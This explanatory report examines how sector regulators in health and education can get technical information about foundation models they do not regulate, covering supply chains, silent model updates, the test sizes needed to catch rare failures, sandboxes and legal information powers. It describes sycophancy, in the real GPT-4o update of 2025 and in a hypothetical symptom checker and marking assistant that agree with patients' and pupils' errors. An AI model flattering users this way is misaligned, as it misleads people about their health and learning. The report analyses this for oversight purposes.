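# How sector regulators can obtain technical information about foundation models they do not regulate

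## Sector regulators and the AI models inside the products they oversee

A sector regulator is a public body with authority over one field, such as medical devices, schools or banks. Many products and institutions in these fields now use foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The regulator usually has no authority over the companies that develop these models. When a product gives bad advice because of something in the underlying model, the regulator needs technical information about how the developer built, tested and changed the model, and how the model fails. The developer often has no obligation to provide it.

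A foundation model is an AI model that its developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains in simple terms that a developer trains a language model by hiding words in a very large body of text and having the model learn to fill the gaps. The resulting model can handle both medicine and schoolwork, although this training is not specific to either. Older AI products, such as software that flags suspected tumours on a scan, learned one task from labelled examples, and their makers could test them on cases held back from the training.

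### From the model provider to the patient or pupil

The chain starts with the model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which develops a foundation model and supplies it to others. A cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. An integrator then builds a product on the model by writing standing instructions, connecting the model to other software, and sometimes fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised examples. A deployer, such as a hospital or school, puts the product to use, and a patient or pupil types in a question.

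Fine-tuning ties the model provider and the integrator together more closely than an ordinary sale of parts would, because both help make the finished product. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the provider contributes the model and the computing power for the extra training, while the integrator contributes data and expertise from its own field.

Real chains are also less orderly than this sequence. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts the links among some 4,500 organisations, using news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. Many of these organisations play several roles at once. In the data, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. About four in five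 of the recorded relationships appear in only one document, and the data do not cover private contracts. A regulator could not rely on public sources to identify the model beneath a particular product.

Writers give these roles conflicting names. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which both bear closely on sector regulators, use different names from each other and from the statutes.

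| Role | Part in the chain | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops a foundation model and supplies it to others | "Developer" or "upstream developer" |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and sells access to it | "Hosting provider" |
| Integrator | Builds a product on someone else's model | "Downstream provider" in the EU AI Act; "sponsor" or "manufacturer" at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); "deployer" for Reed and colleagues; "downstream developer" for Williams and colleagues, if it modifies the model |
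| Deployer | Uses the finished product in its own work | "User" for Reed and colleagues |

### Who knows what

The model provider knows the most about the model, since it holds the training records and test results and knows of failure modes, the recurring ways the model goes wrong under identifiable conditions. But it does not know how its customers will use the model. Wang and colleagues trace this to the technology itself, which lets an integrator fine-tune a working model without knowing how the provider built it and does not require the provider to know what the fine-tuning is for.

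A deployer such as a hospital, by contrast, knows its patients and how a wrong answer could harm them, but it may never have heard of a weakness that the provider's testers found months earlier. Integrators sit between providers and deployers. Reed and colleagues observe that integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than model providers, although they customise the models for the settings where harm occurs. Commercial confidentiality probably keeps much of what a provider knows from reaching integrators and deployers. There are also risks that nobody has noticed, and others that arise only when components from several companies are combined. The deployer may be the first to encounter the latter.

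An integrator can test its own product, but it cannot easily look inside the model it has bought. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a developer who must explain each prediction that a product makes. Because the developer has limited access to the supplier's model, its explanation has to rely on explanations that suppliers provide, which makes it less accurate. How much an integrator can find out depends partly on how it obtained the model. Williams and colleagues expect an integrator that holds the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, to be better placed to identify risks than one that reaches the model only through the provider's interface. They also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. An integrator could weaken the safety training of the model in its own product this way without realising it.

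The integrator cannot see some information that is directly relevant to safety. The law firm Hall Render noted in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the underlying model may influence when a medical device refuses to answer, which content rules it follows and which version is running.

In October 2026, representatives of healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive as a comparison between a manufacturer and a hospital. But the manufacturer may have built the device on another company's model, in which case responsibility moves to a company that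 also lacks the model provider's records.

### Where a sector regulator's authority stops

Most sector regulation applies to whoever makes the product or holds the licence. A device regulator deals with the manufacturer of the device, a financial regulator with the bank, and a school inspectorate with the school. This arrangement assumes, as Reed and colleagues spell out, that regulated organisations know the risks of their activity and can control them.

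With single-purpose AI, a regulator with authority over the developer could get nearly all the relevant information, because the developer had chosen the task, gathered the data and measured the system against known answers. A second evaluator could repeat the measurement. An integrator, which builds a product on another company's model, can hand over its own instructions, its tests and its contract with the supplier, but not records it never received. The FDA is asking how device makers should even detect a change in a third party's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The EU's AI Act places duties on model providers, but the European Commission's AI Office enforces them, not school inspectorates or device regulators.

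There is a serious argument for leaving this boundary alone. Wang and colleagues contend that regulators should concentrate on the uses and effects of general-purpose models rather than on the models themselves, because the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help decide who gets a loan, and the risks of these uses have little in common. They argue that rules aimed at the model end up resting on technical properties such as its size, which are often poor proxies for harm. If that is right, a device regulator is the proper judge of a medical product whatever model it uses, but the regulator would still need to learn how the model fails to judge the product well.

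The boundary matters more because one model can serve many products. According to figures collected by Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. In data from Cen and colleagues, more than 1,000 organisations are within two steps downstream of Google, though this counts several kinds of supplies as well as models.

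In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described the danger of many institutions relying on the same classification algorithm. Its errors become perfectly correlated across them, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts, and the benefit of having several independent decision-makers disappears. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends reliance on a single algorithm against most of the usual objections, partly by arguing that the algorithm could be an ensemble of many different ones.

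That defence helps less when all the products a regulator oversees call one model. Their faults will rarely be perfectly correlated, since each integrator adds instructions and filters that can soften a fault or make it worse. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one repair by the provider can fix every product at once. But until that repair is made, the same fault can appear in clinics, schools and banks, and each regulator has authority over only some of the affected products.

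### Two invented products and their shared fault

In a hypothetical example, two integrators that have no dealings with each other rent the same foundation model from the same provider. One is a small company that sells a symptom-checking assistant to clinics. Patients describe their complaints in ordinary language, and the assistant advises them to call an ambulance, book an appointment or look after themselves at home. The other integrator makes a tutoring and marking assistant for schools. Pupils work through exercises with it, and teachers use it to mark short written answers.

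One weekend the provider updates the model without announcing it. Neither integrator has changed its own software, but the model now agrees more readily with users' mistaken statements. When a patient reported chest pain and said it must be indigestion, the assistant used to urge them to get emergency help. Now it accepts the explanation and suggests an antacid. When a pupil wrote that a tree draws most of its mass from the soil, the assistant used to explain that most of the dry mass comes from carbon dioxide in the air. Now it praises the answer and moves on. When it marks written work, it also gives credit for errors that pupils state with confidence.

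Researchers call this failure sycophancy, and the invented update has a close precedent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together probably weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement. The pre-launch tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI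 began to restore the earlier version.

The episode weakens the assumption that a model provider always knows its model's limits. OpenAI learned of this limit largely from people's use of the model, and it could watch their reactions directly because the problem occurred in its own product. A few hundred patients using a symptom-checking assistant would provide much weaker evidence of a problem, and that evidence would reach the integrator first.

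Sycophancy also persists in newer models. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reported on a Stanford study that repeated the original tests for 50 well-known model behaviours on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

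Providers commonly offer dated versions of a model alongside an undated name that they redirect to newer versions over time. The two invented integrators used the undated name. They could have partly protected themselves by selecting a dated version and keeping it, but providers withdraw those too, so a device or a school contract can easily outlast the model it started with. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) lists one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024, scheduled for retirement in an August 2025 announcement and withdrew eleven weeks after that. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models the study first used were no longer available by mid-July 2026.

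The two products have very different regulators. A device regulator, or a body working under its rules, examines all but the lowest-risk medical devices before sale. It therefore has a file on the symptom-checking assistant that includes its stated purpose and test results, and the manufacturer must answer questions. After the update, the product no longer behaves as the file describes.

The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency does not regulate general commercial chatbots. It has admitted some generative products to a pilot scheme that lets makers sell them without prior authorisation while collecting data from real use. One of these products, made by Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

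Most education regulators have no such file because they do not approve software. In England, for example, Ofsted inspects schools, and Ofqual regulates qualifications and the organisations that award them. A school or group of schools chooses the marking assistant. An inspector who visits after the update may see rising marks and attribute them to good teaching. Somebody could discover the discrepancy, perhaps a year later, by comparing those marks with results from an examination marked by people. Meanwhile, the device regulator might receive a few reports about patients who waited too long to seek care. Neither regulator would have an obvious reason to contact the other or to suspect the model.

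Sector regulators could obtain technical information by several routes. A regulator can demand it under a legal power, or ask an authority that oversees model providers, such as the AI Office. The law can require suppliers to pass documents down the supply chain, as it does for chemicals. A model provider can lodge a master file, a confidential file that product makers may refer to without seeing. It can also publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Governments can supervise a critical supplier directly, as some do with cloud companies that serve banks. Incident reports also provide information, and schools and hospitals can ask for it in their purchasing contracts.

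## What a regulator needs to know and how much it can find by testing

A regulator has to decide what it wants to find out before choosing how to get the information. It can discover some technical facts by testing the finished product, but it can get others only from the integrator or the model provider. People disagree about how much a sector regulator needs the facts that testing can't provide.

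### Seven kinds of technical information

Knowledge of a failure mode is most useful to a regulator when it includes the conditions that trigger the failure. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion paper for the agency's advisers, lists the possibilities that such a device may make things up, give biased content, leave out important medical information or become less accurate over time. These descriptions are too general for a regulator to act on, but it could act on a more specific finding, such as that a model drops its warning about chest pain when the patient suggests a harmless cause.

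A regulator needs to know how a model was tested to understand what its scores mean. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied each in 16 ways and asked the service to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such error in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, but the press reported that it failed in half of emergencies.

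Results by subgroup and language show whether a product works less well for some people. In the same study, the service underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data were compatible with a difference anywhere from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so the study could not establish whether the service treats the groups equally. A provider with larger tests might be able to establish this.

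Safeguards prevent failures or limit their effects. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering out dangerous answers. A version history is a record of when each version of a model ran and what changed, and an update notice is a message to customers about a change. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 contained too little information about the changes.

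Training-data provenance means where the training material came from. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) acknowledges that device makers may struggle to get details of a foundation model's data, architecture and training methods. Logs record individual conversations and ideally include the model version, the material the product gave the model and any safeguard that was triggered. Providers publish some test results in model cards, but the companies that run the product and the model keep the logs.

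| Information | What a health regulator could decide | What an education regulator could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and triggers | Whether any mention of chest pain must bring up a fixed emergency message | Whether schools should stop using the assistant to mark written answers until a repair |
| Evaluation methods and results | Whether the manufacturer must run a trial with patients before sale | Whether the assistant's marks can count towards a qualification or only guide practice |
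| Results by subgroup and language | Which ages and languages the authorisation covers | Whether a teacher must mark the work of pupils still learning the language |
| Safeguards | Whether the manufacturer must add its own check for emergencies | Whether younger pupils can use the tutor unsupervised |
| Version history and update notices | When the manufacturer must test the device again | Which pupils' work a teacher should mark again |
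| Training-data provenance | Whether to disregard a high score because the model may have learned the test questions | Whether past examination papers are a fair test of the marking |
| Logs | Which patients a clinic should contact after a fault | Whether to uphold a pupil's appeal against a mark |

### Telling a model fault from a product fault

An integrator adds its own components around the model, and each can cause faults. Its standing instructions might make an AI tutor so encouraging that it praises mistakes. Retrieval software looks up documents, such as medical guidelines or mark schemes, and adds them to what the model receives. If it fetches last year's mark scheme, even a perfect model will mark answers wrongly. A filter can let a dangerous answer through or block a good one.

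An investigator with enough access could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Save the full record of a failed conversation, including the instructions, the retrieved documents, the model version and the model's answer before any filter changed it.
2. Run the same conversation through the complete product many times, because the same input can produce different answers, and count how often the fault appears.
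3. Send the user's words to the same version of the model without the integrator's additions. If the fault appears about as often, it probably comes from the model.
4. If the fault disappears, put the additions back one by one until it returns.
5. Run the complete product on the previous version of the model. If the fault disappears, the update brought it on.

In the chest-pain example, the bare model would also accept the patient's talk of indigestion, and the previous version would not. The investigator could then attribute the fault to the update.

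Real faults often involve both the model and the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described the same severe asthma attack to five models, 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, both recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A product that limits the model to four options could therefore be dangerous with one supplier's model and safe with another's.

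A second study found the opposite effect. Using the 60 cases from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the researchers sent six models messages written the way patients write. The models did better when they had to choose a letter (84.4% correct) than when they answered freely (78.7%). Part of the gap may arise because a free answer, which often says "if this happens, go to hospital", is hard to translate into one of four levels.

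Sometimes an outsider can guess which part of a system failed. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 runs that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results. Since the advice stayed the same, the fault probably lay in whatever triggers the banner, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

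A company can also reduce the harm from a model fault by changing the product. When OpenAI responded to the problems with the GPT-4o update, it first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. Restoring the earlier model then took about a day. The makers of the symptom checker and the marking assistant could change their instructions just as fast, but they could restore the earlier model only if the provider still offered it.

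### The argument for looking beyond the product

The case for giving sector regulators information about the model itself rests on four premises:

1. People can type so many different things that no test covers them all.
2. A model can change without notice, so a test may describe a version that no longer runs.
3. One model can carry the same fault into many products, and a test of one product says nothing about the others.
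4. Serious failures can be too rare to show up in a test of affordable size.

If all four are true, a regulator that only tests products will miss some dangerous faults and will need information from the model provider to find them.

Small differences in wording can greatly change a chatbot's advice. In an experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

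*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this unreliability in 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times without any standing instructions or tools, so the results concern the models and not products built on them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a group, four for each variant. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

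Some of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 99% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, would manage that only 85% of the time. But testing with a few examples can miss these errors. Among the 12 best models, most of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four variants, so a tester who happened to choose another variant would have found none.

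These percentages do not apply to a symptom checker. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model either answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much like the fault in the two invented products.

There is also good evidence that models change silently. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, held a workshop on changes to AI devices. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants were unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that a manufacturer cannot clearly see.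 They also worried that small, individually harmless updates could add up to a different device.

A fault in one model can reach many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, all with the same default personality, when the company withdrew the update. Changing supplier may not always help. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models, including some from each of the three companies, failed one variant of a spatial puzzle.

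### How many test conversations it takes

To check the premise about rare failures, suppose the symptom checker gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and a regulator tests it with conversations that resemble a random sample of real use. The chance that a single test produces no dangerous advice is 0.999, so the chance that *n* tests all produce none is 0.999ⁿ.

With 100 test conversations, the regulator has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault even once. With 1,000 the chance is 63%. To have a 95% chance, it needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

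*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

A regulator needs to test 2,995 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and a 99% chance takes 4,603. If it finds no fault in 2,995 conversations, it can be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000. A product with 200,000 conversations a year could still give dangerous advice nearly 200 times in that year.

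Other questions need much larger samples. One example of a fault rarely reveals its trigger, so a regulator may need several. If the fault occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, the regulator would need about 9,150 conversations for a 95% chance of collecting at least five examples. If it wanted separate answers for ten languages, it would need about 30,000 conversations to see the fault once in each. If an update doubled the rate to two in 1,000, the regulator would need about 23,500 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

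A model's faults can be rare in practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Seventeen human tutors checked each of the model's 3,617 draft messages before a pupil could see it. They approved about three-quarters with little or no change. A later review found five factual errors, about one per 720 messages. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers looked only at messages that the tutors had edited or rewritten.

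The trial also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. It ran in May and June 2025, and when the researchers published the results in December, they advised anyone repeating it to use a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Somebody also has to recognise the fault when it appears. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes two kinds of error in AI feedback on statistics examinations. Some were obvious, as when the model invented birds and fish in a question about owning dogs or cats. Others were wrong explanations in convincing language, which a student could learn without noticing the mistake, so schools should not expect students to report the worst errors.

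A chatbot's stated confidence does not help much in finding its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot stated high confidence in all 23. A clinician who spent three minutes on each of 3,000 transcripts would need 150 hours. An AI judge would be cheaper, but if three of those transcripts contained real faults, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones would raise about 30 false alarms alongside the three faults.

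All these numbers fall sharply if the tester knows the trigger. Suppose one patient in 200 has chest pain and insists the cause is harmless, and the symptom checker gives dangerous advice to one in five of them. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. But a tester who writes only conversations of this type needs 14 for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 2,995 in a random sample. If the model provider described the trigger, even in one sentence, the tester would need almost 3,000 fewer conversations.

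The provider can supply this sentence only if it knows about the failure, and the four premises do not establish that it does. Even so, if a device regulator had asked OpenAI in April 2025 for the results of its pre-launch sycophancy tests, the company would have had to admit that it had none, and the regulator would have known to test for sycophancy itself.

### The argument for testing only the product

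A foundation model harms a patient or a pupil only through a finished product, which may be the provider's own chatbot. Anyone checking whether the product is safe should therefore examine it together with its instructions, filters and users. Wang and colleagues argue that testing the model alone leaves out the users, the organisation and the purpose that determine whether an answer does harm. They add that fine-tuning and prompting can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. On this view, even thorough model-level results are a poor guide for a device regulator or a school inspectorate.

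The experiment by Bean and colleagues strongly supports this position. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

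In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of conversations, but people often failed to include it in their final answer. Scores on medical examination questions did not predict how well people did when using a model. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on such questions while its users scored below 20%. Conversations in which another AI model played the patient also predicted users' performance poorly.

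This experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now well behind the best models. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher examination score would not show that they do.

An education regulator that judged the model alone would also miss how a chatbot's design affects learning. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school mathematics pupils. An unrestricted chatbot reduced what the pupils learned. A GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead of answers did not reduce learning, but its users learned no more than those with a textbook and notes.

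A regulator can also leave it to manufacturers to get information about the model, so it does not have to become an expert on foundation models itself. The FDA repeats its older guidance that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over that software's life cycle but is still responsible for the safety of the device. If a manufacturer knows too little about the model to show that its product is safe, the regulator can refuse to authorise the product. The manufacturer then has a strong reason to get the information from its supplier or find another supplier.

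This argument shows that good model results do not prove a product is safe. It is weaker as an objection to using model information to decide what to test. A patient who describes chest pain badly is in more danger if the model also tends to agree that it is indigestion, and a regulator that knows about this tendency can test for it. A product test also cannot reveal an update that the provider makes a week later. Refusing authorisation works only where products need it, and most school software does not. A regulator that tests products therefore gains more from triggers, evaluation methods and update notices than from details of how the provider trained the model.

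### What regulators can test themselves or through others

A small team can do useful work. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, four researchers in Australia, collected 2,520 responses from six models for their second study. They needed someone to write software that sent the questions and recorded the answers, doctors to write and check realistic cases, and the statistical knowledge to compare the results. The medical checks were essential. An independent doctor found that rewriting had changed the content or urgency of eight of the 60 cases, and the team replaced them. The two AI judges that graded the free-text answers disagreed on 11.5% of them.

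The researchers could test the general models through the interfaces that providers sell to software developers, but they could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. An ordinary account is enough to test a product as the public sees it. To find out where a fault comes from, a regulator also needs access to the bare model, the integrator's instructions and logs, and the previous version. Access to the previous version usually depends on the provider.

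Realistic test messages are harder to get than software. In the psychiatric triage study, an AI model wrote the messages, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right answer. Worried people do not usually write like this. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI advice on when to seek care, cites a national survey in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. It also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night. A regulator that wants to know how patients will fare has to recruit people like them, as Bean and colleagues did, which costs far more than running a script.

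An education regulator has an advantage in testing because examination boards hold large numbers of answers that people have already marked. It could ask a board or a university to run several thousand of these through the marking assistant every month and compare the assistant's marks with the human ones. If confident but wrong answers suddenly began to earn credit, the change would show up within weeks. The answers should be unpublished, since the model may have seen published ones in training.

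Health regulators can also use a sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies and a regulator test new products and see how the rules apply to them. The MHRA runs one called the AI Airlock. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* lists a pilot project on an AI system's invented and inconsistent answers. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records 51 applications for seven places. A committee with members from the health service, other regulators and universities advised on the work.

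The programme found that controlled testing does not adequately reproduce real use, and that a language model's behaviour alone can significantly change a product based on it. Without active safeguards, some products began to do things outside their intended purpose. Another report, the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, states that the manufacturer's intent "does not always determine the LLM's output".

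In the second phase of the AI Airlock, the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The agency helped to frame the questions and advised on methods. Several products went through expert workshops only. The MHRA learns from the programme how its rules work for AI products, but it still depends on the companies' own results, and with seven places the programme cannot check every product on the market. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, this phase will concentrate on monitoring devices after sale and throughout their lives.

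Monitoring of this kind depends on a baseline. Participants in the February workshop wanted manufacturers to measure performance continuously before and after a change, so that they could recognise a real shift. The maker of the symptom checker could run the same set of conversations every night and compare the results. If the set had included 14 conversations about chest pain and indigestion, the maker would probably have noticed the fault on the first night after the update. The FDA has proposed common benchmarks, which could save each manufacturer from inventing its own set.

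The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. It has relied mainly on agreements with developers rather than legal powers. It prioritises national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so its usual tests are unlikely to show how a model responds to a patient with chest pain. But it has engineers and working relationships with model providers that most sector regulators lack, and anyone can use its testing software, Inspect.

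A device regulator could supply medical cases and doctors to grade the answers. The institute would run the cases on the bare model and, if the provider agreed, on the previous version. An education regulator could do the same with pupils' answers. The institute's agreement with the provider might limit what it could pass on to the regulator. The regulator would also still have to test the finished product.

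## Legal powers to demand information and how far they reach

Some facts about a model exist only in a company's records, and whether the company must hand them over depends on the law. An information-gathering power lets a regulator compel a named class of persons to provide information, and is backed by a sanction. The statute specifies whom the regulator may address and for what purpose, what the recipient must provide and may withhold, and what happens if it refuses. Any of these terms can defeat a demand to a model provider. For example, a power to question manufacturers does not cover a provider that is not legally a manufacturer, and a power to investigate privacy breaches does not obviously cover a chatbot that agrees too readily with patients.

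Some regulators can compel only the firms they license or inspect to provide information, while others can compel anyone who holds relevant information, including companies they do not otherwise regulate. A regulator with no power over a model provider can still ask it for information, but the provider may refuse without penalty.

The terms on which regulators can demand information vary, as three powers show. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file reports under section 6(b) of its founding statute. The UK's data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can demand information by issuing information notices. In the EU, Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, demand information.

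| | FTC section 6(b) order | ICO information notice | EU market surveillance demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be addressed | Most businesses, but not banks | Organisations that handle personal data; any person, when the ICO suspects certain breaches | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and others with duties under EU product law |
| Purpose | Studying an industry | Enforcing data protection law | Checking that a product complies |
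| What must be handed over | Sworn written answers and documents | Information the ICO reasonably needs | Documents, technical specifications and data, with access to embedded software where necessary |
| Sanction | Court order and daily penalties | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalties set by each country |
| What may be withheld | Legally privileged material and some protected communications | Some communications with lawyers, and answers that would reveal certain offences | No general exemption for trade secrets, but the authority must protect them |

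### The FTC's orders to makers of AI companions

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequately evaluating the risks to children. The commission did not have to suspect any of the seven companies of breaking the law to issue the orders.

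The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer 23 items under oath. The companies had to describe their tests before launch and before any update that materially changed a product's features, accuracy or reliability. They also had to list the safeguards they had considered and rejected, with reasons, and the job title of whoever approved each version. The order also required monthly complaint counts and documents about concerns employees had raised. A regulator could learn from such answers whether anyone had noticed a fault before an update went out.

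The order defines companions broadly enough to include programs that offer "social, educational, or professional advice". The symptom-checking assistant and the marking assistant might both fit this definition, but the order bound only the seven companies that received it.

The FTC's order requires much less information about a model that the recipient did not develop. For each product, the company must name the model, give its dates and say whether a third party made it. Only a company that developed the model must describe the training data and how it trained and tested the model. A company that uses a supplier's model must describe its own testing of the product and hand over its agreement with the supplier. Within 14 days, it must tell the FTC which questions it cannot fully answer and give the names and addresses of whoever holds the missing information.

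If the maker of the marking assistant received such an order, its answer would therefore identify the model provider but probably reveal little about the update that made the model agree with pupils' mistakes. The FTC could then send the provider an order too. A regulator with power only over the integrator would learn who the provider is but could not compel it to provide information.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a company that receives one of these orders can petition the commission to limit or quash it, and the commission can go to federal court if the company does not comply. The answers are not meant for law enforcement, but they can influence which cases the commission brings later.

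A sector regulator would struggle to benefit from an FTC section 6(b) study. These studies usually end in a public staff report, and the FTC promises to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. A device regulator reading the report might learn that some companies do not test for sycophancy, but not which ones. The FTC can share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will protect it and use it for law enforcement, but a body that inspects schools would not easily qualify.

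Studies are also slow. The FTC began a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024 and published the staff report (2025) a year later. A regulator deciding whether to take a symptom checker off the market could not wait that long.

The FTC has since turned to a more forceful power, the civil investigative demand, which is a subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. The commission opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC was also investigating METR, which evaluates models for developers. On 14 October the commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI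 and Anthropic.

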